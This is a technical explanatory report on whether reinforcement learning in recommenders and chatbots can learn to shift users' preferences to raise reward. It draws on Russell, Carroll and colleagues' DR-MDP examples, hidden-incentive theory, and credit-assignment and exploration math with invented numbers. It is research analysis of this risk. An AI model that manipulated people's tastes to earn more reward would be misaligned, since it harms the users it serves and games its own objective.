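# Can reinforcement learning discover long-horizon strategies for shifting people's preferences?

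## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Companies use it in some recommender systems (the programs that pick which posts, videos or products a person sees) and to train chatbots. In both settings, much of the score comes from people's responses, such as a click, a minute of watching or a thumbs-up. But what a system shows or tells people can change what they want. A program that collects its score over months of contact with one person might therefore score highest by making that person easier to please. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants or how they evaluate things, and this report concerns shifts caused by an AI system's own actions. In theory, causing such a shift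 can earn the highest score, but it is much less settled whether training would ever discover that strategy.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms had already learned to change people's preferences. Companies typically design these content-selection algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell wrote that the solution is to change users so that they become more predictable, rather than simply to show them things they like, because the system can then feed them items they are likely to click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind as any rational agent learns to modify its surroundings. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the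 consequences.

Russell repeated the argument, with a qualification, in the World Economic Forum's video interview *What is AI?* (2022). He said that the way to maximize clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", and that algorithms have learned to do this, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". The companies hold the data that could confirm this, trillions of clicks and swipes a week, and outside researchers cannot access it.

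In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff agreed in principle that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubted that existing systems already do. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any accuracy an algorithm gained from it would be drowned out by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they are likely to click on given their present tastes. Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. If a feed introduces someone to a new video channel and they go on to watch fifty of its videos, the feed has benefited from changing their behavior, but they may have liked that kind of video all along.

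Russell reasons from what achieving the highest score requires, while Freitas-Groff reasons from what a learner could plausibly detect. Both could be right, and explaining how requires defining some terms.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

In a video feed, for example, the program being trained to choose videos is the *agent*. Each time the user wants something to watch, the agent observes a *state* (its record of the user and the session so far), takes an *action* (shows one video) and receives a *reward* (1 for a click, 0 otherwise). Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose each action. An *episode* is one run of interaction from start to finish, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Training changes the policy to raise its average return.

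The standard formal description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

which is the expected return over $H$ steps. $H$ is the *optimization horizon*: how many future steps of reward the training objective counts. Many systems have no sharp cutoff and use a discount factor instead, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its distance. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines reinforcement learning in this form, as learning a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. With a factor of 0.99, a click a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of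 a click now. An agent that maximizes only the immediate reward, with $H=1$ or a discount factor of 0, is *myopic*. It has nothing to gain by giving up a click today for ten clicks next month.

Once the objective is written down, the learner still has to find a policy that scores well on it. It does not start out knowing how users respond, so it runs some policy, observes the rewards, and adjusts the policy toward whatever seems to have worked. This requires *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Suppose a user clicks on 41 videos this month after 38 the month before. Any of several hundred earlier recommendations might have caused the increase, or none of them, if the user merely had a free weekend. The learner also gets evidence only about actions it takes. If the current policy never shows a certain sequence of videos, the learner has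 no data on how watching it affects people, and the policy will keep leaving it out. *Exploration* means trying actions that the current policy does not yet rate best, usually giving up some immediate reward.

### The person as part of the environment

In an ordinary MDP, one fixed reward function scores every step. That suits a board game. It suits a person badly, since the same recommendation may please someone in March and bore them in June, partly because of what the system showed them in April. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a Berkeley paper with Russell among its five authors, extend the formalism to cover this. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds a set of possible "cognitive states" of the person, written $\theta$, and a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each. The transition function now gives the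 probability of the next outside state *and* the next cognitive state:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

An action can thus move the person's way of judging things just as it can move anything else in the environment.

Carroll and colleagues use $\theta$ for anything that affects how someone evaluates what happens to them, including preferences, beliefs and moods. This is broader than the preference change Freitas-Groff had in mind. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to treat a change of belief alone as a change of reward function, but they doubt that any available technique can use a person's feedback to tell the two apart. A click log cannot, because a click looks the same whether the user has come to want something or has just found out about it.

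Once $\theta$ can change, someone has to choose which version of the person's preferences to use when scoring each step. One option is to use the preferences the person has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. A recommender that maximizes clicks over time comes close to this, since each click reflects the user's preferences when the item appears. Scoring every step by the person's final preferences is worse, because their earlier preferences then don't count at all. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final-preference scoring, since people compare answers after reading them.

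In their running example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy content or does nothing, and Bob is in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced. Showing the content puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to the natural one. Bob hates the content in his natural state and scores it at −100, but once influenced he scores it at +100. A system that always shows the content therefore gets −100 on the first step and +100 on every step after that, so its running total goes −100, 0, +100.

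Over $H$ steps that comes to $100(H-2)$. If leaving natural Bob alone earns $c$ per step, influencing him earns more when $100(H-2) > cH$. This never holds at two steps if $c$ is zero or more, but it holds at three if $c$ is below about 33. For $c$ in that range, an agent with a horizon shorter than three steps leaves Bob as he is, and one with a horizon of three or more converts him at once and keeps him converted. The reward signal has no term for conspiracies or conversion, and the agent is only adding up Bob's own verdicts.

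(Nor does the arithmetic show that the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same structure, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman named Diana off the couch, against her wishes, and she is glad of the nudging once she has some energy. Many readers will feel differently about Diana than about Bob. Whether training can find a preference shift and whether the shift is a harm are separate matters.)

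They also prove a general result, for a simplified class of problems. The person has just two reward functions, an original and a shifted one. The environment is finite and deterministic, a particular action in some reachable state causes the shift, and nothing can undo it. Suppose that some policy, once the shift has happened, earns a higher average reward per step in the long run than the best policy that never causes it. Then over a sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy causes the shift. (Bob falls just outside these conditions, since leaving him alone restores his old self, but his numbers work out the same way.)

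The proof uses little more than averaging. Consider a policy that goes to a state where the shift is possible, triggers it, and then takes whatever actions yield the most reward. Triggering the shift may sacrifice a lot of reward, but that loss is finite and the advantage accrues at every later step, so a long enough run makes up for it. How long depends on the sizes of the loss and the advantage. Suppose the influence loses 100 clicks through recommendations that the user ignores, and the shifted user clicks 0.01 times more per video. Making up the lost clicks takes 10,000 videos, or 200 days for someone who watches fifty a day, and the objective would have to count every click at close to full weight throughout that time. The theorem holds whether the advantage is 0.01 or 10, but a learner is much more likely to notice the larger one.

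The advantage of influence also has to last. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influencing loses 10 on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on downward as the effect wears off. At a horizon of five, influence totals 4 and inaction totals 5. At six, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead through fifteen. From sixteen onward, inaction earns more. Some kinds of influence earn the most reward at a horizon of one. Clickbait, for example, gains a click now but loses the user's trust later, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to move away from it.

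Shortening the horizon therefore does not guarantee that influence stops being rewarded, and a system's horizon is not always clear. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that looks myopic. A model predicts how long the user's whole session will last after each candidate video, the system shows the video with the highest prediction, and engineers then retrain the model on the resulting data. No step involves explicit planning. But the predicted session length serves as an estimate of long-run value, and picking the best prediction, collecting new data and retraining amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find over the period the metric covers. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate long-term predictions are hard to get, that users and catalogs change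 while the loop runs, and that real systems filter and re-rank their recommendations. Even so, an engineer who calls such a system myopic may be wrong about its effective objective.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Russell's claim concerns policies that training has actually produced. A vocabulary for the distance between them comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The title refers to an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs, for instance by making its users easier to predict. They define three terms:

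- An incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would increase performance, whether that means reward or accuracy.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given sufficient capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behavior.

An incentive can be present but hidden, as in ordinary machine learning. A model would score higher on its final test if it were fitted to the test examples, but engineers keep those examples out of training, so no amount of capacity or practice would lead the model to fit them. Making an agent myopic is supposed to hide the incentive to change users in a similar way, because the benefits of changing them arrive after the only reward the agent optimizes.

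A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive that has been revealed. Krueger and colleagues give several reasons: the learner has too little capacity or data, the prediction problem is too hard, another incentive dominates, or the failure is due to chance. Freitas-Groff's objection closely matches two of these. Noise is a shortage of data relative to the size of the effect, and the larger gain from catering to existing tastes is a dominating incentive. Freitas-Groff had already conceded that the incentive is present, and came close to conceding that it is revealed by allowing that a sophisticated enough system would act on it. Freitas-Groff and Russell disagree about whether today's learners pursue it.

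The theorem cannot settle that, because it does not involve a learner. Carroll and colleagues assume that the person's reward functions, and the way they change, are known. Their proof constructs the influencing policy directly and compares totals, without using training data or a starting policy. It establishes only that the incentive is present under the stated conditions. Carroll and colleagues list whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term influence among the empirical questions that remain. Russell was a coauthor of the paper, which appeared two years after the interview.

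Bob is a misleadingly easy case in this respect. An agent that chooses between the two actions by coin flip will show him the content twice in a row in a quarter of its attempts. It then receives rewards of −100 and +100, a change that would be hard to miss. If Bob's preferences shifted only after weeks of exposure, and the reward were a slight increase in his click rate amid ordinary variation, the optimal policy might be the same, but a learner could train for a very long time without finding it.

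The objection about dominating incentives needs qualifying, because a large gain from matching present tastes does not cancel a small gain from changing them. The agent can have both gains when the same videos produce them, but otherwise it has to give up clicks now, and the question is whether the later gain exceeds that loss, which the theorem does address. The larger gain certainly comes first in training, since it is immediate and easy to measure. A learner that has exhausted the easy improvements might then find the smaller gain, depending on how much data that takes and whether the policy still tries anything new by then.

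When a trained agent leaves its users' preferences alone, the result is hard to interpret. The incentive to shift them may have been hidden from the agent, or it may have been revealed but the agent had too little training to act on it. To address this, Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that any revealed incentive should affect behavior. They found that some supposedly myopic learners still learned the long-term strategy.

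### Side effect, selection and plan

Preferences can shift as a side effect of what an algorithm recommends. So even if a platform's records showed that users grew more extreme the longer they used it, that would not show that the algorithm had learned to change them. A wholly myopic recommender would show angry political videos if they got clicks from users as they are today. The audience might then become angrier over the months without that change adding anything to the system's score. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing the incentive for a behavior does not prevent it, since it may still occur incidentally.

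Russell's claim is stronger. It requires that training *selected* the behavior because policies that changed people's tastes collected more reward later. In principle, an experiment could separate the two cases by retraining the system in a setting where users react to each video as before but their tastes never change, which removes that later reward. The shift was a side effect if the system still recommends the same videos, whereas different recommendations would show that the reward from shifting people was shaping the policy. Nobody can hold real users' tastes fixed, which is one reason so much of the research uses simulated users.

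The word "incentive" can blur this distinction. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function evolve differently than it would have without the system. They deliberately include accidental influence, such as that of an agent whose only goal is to act as randomly as possible. If its random behavior happens to change people, they count that as an incentive for influence, even though the change earns the agent nothing. Other researchers use narrower definitions that exclude such cases. The broad definition is useful for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, but it is too broad for asking what reinforcement learning can discover, because an agent that changes people by accident hasn't discovered how to change them.

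Selection does not require a plan either. A policy might learn the rule "show new accounts a lot of outrage in their first week" because earlier versions that did so got higher returns. By following that rule, the policy could carry out a months-long strategy without any part of the network representing what the user will be like in a month. By contrast, an agent *plans* a shift when it predicts how the person will change in response to its actions and chooses its actions based on that prediction. Such an agent would need an accurate enough model of how people change and an objective that the change would serve, but it would not need to have stumbled on the strategy during training or traced a late reward back to its cause.

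## Theory of credit assignment: finding a small, late payoff in noise

A learner that does not plan to shift people's preferences can learn to do so only through its own rewards. Episodes in which it shifts preferences must earn more reward, on average, than episodes in which it does not, and the difference must be clear enough to move the policy toward shifting them. How much data this takes depends on how the training method uses rewards to update the policy.

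### The policy gradient

*Policy gradient* methods estimate which small change to a network's weights would raise the average return, make that change, and repeat. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the direction of the change as

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

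Here $w$ stands for the network's weights (most papers use $\theta$, which already denotes a person's cognitive state above). $\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$, and $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ is the credit for the action. Positive credit raises the action's probability and negative credit lowers it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the episodes the current policy might produce, which a learner approximates with the batch of episodes it has.

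The difficulty with late payoffs comes entirely from $\Psi_t$. It can be the return of the whole episode, which gives every action the same credit, but the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onward is better, since an action cannot affect what came before it. Both are right on average. In any single episode, however, the credit for an early action includes the effects of every accident that followed. If a user breaks a leg on day 40 and spends a month watching videos, the video from day 1 gets credit for those clicks, just as it gets less credit if another user loses their phone. These accidents cancel out only over many episodes. When session rewards vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum of $H$ of them has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{H}$, so when credit is the sum of later rewards, it is noisiest for the earliest actions.

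Some methods for training language models still credit whole episodes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs a group of attempts at the same prompt, scores each attempt once at the end, and credits every action in an attempt with its score minus the group's average. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that this provides no credit assignment within an attempt. If a chatbot's third message changed someone's mind and its thirtieth closed a sale, both get the same credit as the small talk between them.

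Subtracting the group's average is an example of a *baseline*, a prediction of the return that does not depend on the action. Suppose users typically yield 500 over the next hundred sessions, and one episode yields 507. With a baseline, the action's credit is 7. Without one it is 507, and the learner pushes up whatever it happened to do, good or bad. Baselines add no systematic error, because the probabilities of all the actions must sum to one:

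$$\sum_a \pi_w(a\mid s)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a\mid s) = \nabla_w \sum_a \pi_w(a\mid s) = \nabla_w 1 = 0.$$

Adding the same amount to every action's credit therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. Subtracting the best prediction from an action's credit gives an estimate of its *advantage*, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's usual behavior in that state, if the policy carries on as usual afterwards.

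A baseline removes only the variation that the learner could have predicted, so unpredictable events, such as a broken leg, still add noise to the outcome. A baseline can also go out of date during an episode. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, criticize GRPO for using the average outcome from the starting state as the baseline for every later state, even though the chance of success changes along the way.

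### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose each session with a user yields a reward with standard deviation 1, independent of the other sessions. An influencing action costs 0.5 now and adds 0.01 to each of the next 100 sessions, for a net gain of 0.5. The return over those sessions has a standard deviation of about 10. To compare the influencing action with an ordinary one, a learner runs $n$ episodes of each and subtracts one average return from the other. The standard error of this difference is $10\sqrt{2/n}$. The true difference of 0.5 equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 3,200.

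An action that gains 0.5 immediately can be judged on that session alone. The noise is then 1 instead of 10, so about 32 episodes per option are enough. A late payoff of the same size takes a hundred times as many episodes to detect.

(Two standard errors is a convention. With that much data the estimate has the right sign about 98% of the time. A policy gradient learner does not wait for it, and updates after every batch, so with less data its policy mostly wanders, with a slight drift toward the better action.)

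The influencing action's immediate loss is as easy to detect as an immediate gain would be. A learner that uses only data from the first session needs about 32 episodes to detect the loss of 0.5.

### Why persistence matters

Delay alone does not explain the figure of 3,200. The same total benefit could arrive early and stop, or the small benefit could continue far beyond 100 sessions. The table compares a lasting shift, which adds 0.01 to every session counted, with a temporary effect, which adds 0.1 to each of the next ten sessions. Both begin with a loss of 0.5.

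| Later sessions counted | Lasting shift: net gain | Lasting shift: episodes per option | Temporary effect: net gain | Temporary effect: episodes per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.4 | 550 (to detect a loss) | 0.5 | 350 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.5 | 3,200 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 260 | 0.5 | 12,800 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 90 | 0.5 | 32,000 |

If noise is independent across sessions, a longer horizon makes a permanent change in someone's tastes easier to detect and a temporary one harder. A permanent change that adds $\delta$ to the reward in each of $H$ sessions produces a signal of $\delta H$ against noise of $\sigma\sqrt{H}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\delta\sqrt{H}/\sigma$ once the initial loss is small by comparison. A temporary change adds a fixed total, so its ratio shrinks as $1/\sqrt{H}$ and the number of episodes needed to detect it grows in proportion to $H$.

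When the shift lasts, longer episodes reduce the data needed by less than the drop in the number of episodes suggests, because each episode contains more sessions. The learner has to observe about 320,000 sessions per option with 100-session episodes and about 90,000 with 1,000-session episodes. No episode length brings the figure below 80,000.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the extreme case of a temporary effect. Their agent labeled handwritten digits and received the reward for each label immediately, and no label affected any later digit. They made the algorithm credit each label with later rewards too, over horizons from 1 to 256 steps, so all the additional credit was noise. The theory predicts that the number of labels needed to reach 99% accuracy is a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon. The results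 fit this prediction closely, though less well at short horizons and for large models.

Wei and colleagues measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. They divided the variance of the estimated gradient by the squared size of its mean, which gives roughly the number of episodes a batch needs for the signal to equal the noise. When episodes lengthened fortyfold, from 5 steps to 200, this ratio rose by a similar factor, from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot. They had rescaled the total reward to between 0 and 1 at every length, so longer episodes could not bring more reward, whereas with a lasting shift in preferences they would.

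The square-root rule also assumes that rewards arrive throughout the episode. For reasoning and agent tasks with a single reward at the end, *The Variance of Thought* (2026) distinguishes between sampling a good action and estimating its advantage well enough to act on it. The number of samples needed grows polynomially for sampling a good action, but exponentially with the remaining horizon for estimating its advantage. A recommender that collects clicks every day has an easier problem than a chatbot that gets one rating at the end of a long conversation.

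### Estimated values in place of late rewards

A learner can also avoid the noise by not waiting for the late rewards. In *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, it trains a second function, the *critic*, to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each state, meaning the future reward to expect from there. The credit for an action becomes

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the reward now, plus the estimated value of the state the action led to (multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$), minus the estimated value of the state it started from. Suppose that in the illustration the state records that a user has shifted, and the critic correctly values shifted users at 1.0 more than others. With no discounting, the credit for the influencing action averages −0.5 + 1.0, with the noise of only one session. About 32 episodes per option are then enough, instead of 3,200.

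The critic still has to learn that shifted users are worth more. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) shows when temporal difference (TD) learning needs less data for this than direct comparison. In the paper's example, a company tests 100 versions of a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy. Direct comparison counts the sales from each version separately, which takes a very large number of visitors. TD learning uses checkout visitors from all versions to estimate a single sale rate, then multiplies it by each version's click-through rate.

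Cheikhi and Russo also show that the error in comparing two options by TD learning depends on how soon their paths meet. Once two users reach the same state, the critic gives both the same estimate of future reward, so any error in that estimate cancels in the comparison. In a simulation with 120 steps, TD learning compared two starting states with up to a hundred times less squared error than direct estimation, and its error stayed constant as the horizon grew. But when they made the paths meet only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates.

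A lasting preference shift is close to that last case. Shifted and unshifted users remain in different states for as long as the shift lasts, so the persistence that makes the payoff large also keeps their paths from meeting. TD learning can still help if other users already have the tastes that influence would produce. In the illustration, showing that the value of shifted users justifies the initial loss still takes about 320,000 sessions from each kind of user, as many as direct comparison does, but the sessions can come from people who acquired those tastes on their own. For example, a feed with many politically extreme users could estimate the value of such users before it had made anyone more extreme.

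This shortcut assumes that a converted user behaves like someone who always had those tastes. If converts drift back or click less, the critic overestimates their value, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error. Cheikhi and Russo note the same risk in estimating purchases at checkout, where the estimate is biased if the page a visitor saw affects whether they buy. Recording each person's route in the state removes the bias, but it also removes the pooling that let TD learning learn from less data. If the state does not record the relevant tastes at all, the next state's value is the same whether or not the user has shifted, and the credit for influence stays at −0.5 however long training runs.

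A critic's value estimates start out wrong, even when it has a good description of the state. Each update corrects a state's value using the estimate for the next state, so information about a late reward moves back one step at a time. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, shows that this causes a large, long-lasting bias. In the simplest version, with one round of updates per step back, a reward 100 steps away needs about 100 rounds to affect the first action's credit. Errors move back the same way. If the critic is consistently wrong by 0.01 per session over 100 sessions, the errors add up to 1.0, enough to hide the whole benefit of the shift or to show a benefit where there is none. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) links such accumulated error to poor performance on long tasks.

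Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than variance, because a biased learner can end up with a poor policy even with unlimited data. To balance the two, they sum the one-step credits from the action onward, weighting the one $l$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the one-step credit, and $\lambda=1$ gives the actual discounted return minus a baseline. In their pole-balancing task, learning was fastest with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the weights fade over about 17 steps. Later rewards affect the action's credit mainly through the critic, so credit for a payoff spread over 100 sessions depends heavily on the critic's accuracy.

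Wei and colleagues compared GRPO, which has no critic, with a method that relies on one. On the pendulum task, GRPO overtook the version that relied most on its critic at batches of 4 episodes when episodes lasted 5 steps, 256 at 25 steps, and 65,536 at 200 steps. A critic was most useful when the horizon was long and data were scarce, but larger batches could average out GRPO's noise and not the critic's bias.

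### Can a large platform average the noise away?

Freitas-Groff argued in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* partly that noise would swamp any gain from changing people. But sampling noise alone is a weak obstacle for a big platform. With ten million users split evenly between the two actions in the illustration, the standard error of the difference is about 0.006, and the gain of 0.5 is nearly 80 times that.

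Companies have measured slow effects on users at this scale. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners' long-run sensitivity to ads was about three times their short-run sensitivity. In another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect of advertising on listening took more than a year to stabilize. Google's *Focus on the Long-Term* measured lasting changes in how readily people click on search ads and built a model that predicts these changes from short-term metrics, much as a critic does.

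In these studies, researchers already suspected a particular effect and designed an experiment to test for it. The Pandora researchers varied the number of ads and kept each listener in the same group throughout. A recommender in training varies thousands of choices at once, without any prior indication of which will matter a year later.

If the learner randomizes those choices independently, they add variance but no bias. If the choice in each later session moves the reward by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5, the variance per session rises from 1 to 1.25, and the number of episodes needed rises from 3,200 to about 4,000. The number of candidate actions is a bigger problem. Among 1,000 actions with no effect, about 23 will look better than the alternative by at least two standard errors by chance, so the learner needs more data to tell the one real effect from the false ones.

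Choices are also often correlated, so training can credit one behavior for reward that another produced. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a small policy was trained with GRPO. Reward depended on the quality of an action, and a separate trait was merely correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function stayed the same. If videos that shift preferences also tend to get immediate clicks, a recommender could learn to show more of them without ever detecting the late payoff. The preference shift would then be a side effect, in the sense of the previous section.

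Varying the whole policy avoids having to credit separate actions. Evolution strategies, which *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies to language-model agents, make small random changes to the network's weights, run complete episodes with each changed version, and compare the returns. This is closer to what the Pandora researchers did when they kept listeners in fixed groups. Comparing whole policies removes a source of variance that grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, but the noise in the return itself remains. In the illustration, comparing two policies that differ only in the influencing action would still take about 3,200 episodes of each.

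Differences between users can weaken the square-root rule. Suppose some people are heavier users, so average reward per session varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.1. That difference repeats in every session instead of averaging out. Over 100 sessions, it doubles the variance of the return and raises the number of episodes needed to about 6,400. Over 1,000 sessions, the lasting shift requires nearly 1,000 episodes instead of 90. A baseline that uses each person's history can remove most of this extra variance. Differences in how people *respond* are harder to handle. If the influence works on one user in five, its average effect is −0.5 + 0.2, a loss of 0.3, so a policy that treats everyone alike would earn more by avoiding it. To gain from the influence, the learner has to identify the susceptible fifth and collect enough episodes from them, which a platform with millions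 of users may well be able to do.

A discount factor can cancel the payoff. Schulman and colleagues explain that discounting in effect drops an action's consequences beyond about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ per session, the gain in the illustration falls from 0.5 to about 0.13. The noise also falls, from 10 to 6.6, but the learner still needs about 21,000 episodes per option instead of 3,200. With $\gamma=0.98$, the influencing action's discounted return is about 0.075 lower than the alternative's, so even a learner with unlimited data would learn to avoid it. A step can also be shorter than a session. If each video is a step and the user watches fifty a day, a factor of 0.99 covers about two days.

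The policy also changes while the learner is measuring it. At one session a day, a 100-session episode takes more than three months, and a company that retrains its recommender every night goes through about 100 versions of the policy in that time. The measured return then mixes the value of influence under all of them. This could matter a great deal, because the advantage of influence depends on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose the 0.01 gain appears only in sessions where the recommender shows content that suits the new taste, and the current policy does so a quarter of the time. Influence then loses 0.5 now and gains 0.25 later, so an accurate gradient lowers its probability, and adding users only makes that estimate more precise.

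The learner could get past this if it first learned to serve people who already have the taste, which earns reward immediately. Once it shows them suitable content most of the time, converting others starts to increase its total reward too, and the gradient for influence changes sign. By then, however, the policy may have almost stopped taking the influencing action, and an action that the policy never takes gets no credit.

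## Theory of exploration: does the learner ever try the strategy?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the learner could compare thousands of episodes containing the influence with thousands without it. Any policy with some randomness will produce such episodes if the influence is a single action, but it may never complete the influence if that takes a series of actions that work only in combination.

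### The worst case

Suppose an agent chooses among $A$ actions at each of $T$ steps, and exactly one sequence of choices earns a reward. There are $A^T$ sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only one of them. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for every algorithm there is some task of this size on which it must try about half of the sequences to have an even chance of finding the best policy. That is about 512 episodes with two actions and ten steps, which a computer can easily run, but more than $10^{23}$ with three actions and fifty steps.

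Algorithms that explore more or less at random nevertheless solve many tasks of that length. For the first fifty steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions per step, the worst-case bound is above $10^{25}$ timesteps, but two standard algorithms each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

### The effective horizon

Random play usually earns some reward, which can be enough to identify a good action. In a game where every good move scores a point, an agent that plays at random after a good first move scores more, on average, than one that plays at random after a bad first move. The agent can therefore pick the right first move before it knows any other. Laidlaw and colleagues based an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP) on this idea. Its two settings are $k$, the number of steps it searches exhaustively, and $m$, the number of times it repeats each trial.

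1. From the starting state, GORP lists every sequence of $k$ actions.
2. It plays each sequence $m$ times, acting at random after the $k$-th action until the episode ends, and averages the returns.
3. It finds the sequence with the highest average and fixes the first action of that sequence as its choice for step one.
4. It moves on to step two, replays the action it has fixed, and searches again from there. It continues until it has fixed an action for every step.

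With $k=1$, GORP acts greedily on the random policy's values, meaning it always takes the action with the highest average return when followed by random play.

The whole search takes $T^2A^km$ timesteps, which equals $T^2A^{k+\log_A m}$. The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of $k+\log_A m$ that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. It is roughly how many steps ahead the agent must search exhaustively, before switching to random play, to identify the best next action. It replaces the full length $T$ in the exponent, so a long task with a short effective horizon takes relatively few timesteps to solve.

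If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about $T$, and GORP does no better than brute force. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon hardly depends on $T$. The effective horizon is the same if the agent receives all the points at the end, because the average over random playthroughs includes rewards however late they come. Delay alone therefore does not make exploration fail, although in a less predictable world it adds the noise that the previous section described.

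To test whether this describes algorithms that people use, Laidlaw and colleagues took 155 deterministic tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video game benchmark, and 33 small grid worlds. They enumerated every reachable state of each task and calculated the random policy's values exactly. Acting greedily on those values was optimal in 104 tasks. PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy gradient method) found an optimal policy within five million timesteps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. In those 15, a few steps of lookahead before the random play were also enough to find an optimal policy.

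The effective horizon predicts more than this yes-or-no property does, because it also reflects how precisely the learner must estimate the values. It correctly classified 86% of tasks as solved or unsolved by PPO, against 63% for the worst-case formula. Its rank correlation with the number of timesteps PPO needed was 0.81, against 0.24 for the formula. It was worse at predicting how much extra intermediate rewards would speed up learning, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO. Because designers generally build games so that a beginner scores something early, the large share of games with short effective horizons is a poor guide to how often a similar property holds for changing a person's mind.

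People also do not respond the same way twice. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made the same 155 tasks unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at every step that the agent's previous action would repeat. GORP, which relies on returning to exactly the same state, solved only 26. A successor called SQIRL trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from any state, so it can pool evidence from similar states. It solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, another standard algorithm. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. It never searched more than five steps ahead. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each task, so it is more useful for explaining why some tasks are easy than as a practical algorithm.

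### An illustration: ten steps to a changed preference

In an invented example, a recommender shows either ordinary or influencing content at each of ten steps. Ordinary content gives a reward of 0, and influencing content gives −1 because the user enjoys it less. If all ten items are influencing, the user's tastes change and the recommender receives a total bonus of 100. With only nine, it receives no bonus. The optimal policy is to show influencing content at every step, which returns 90, compared with 0 for showing only ordinary content.

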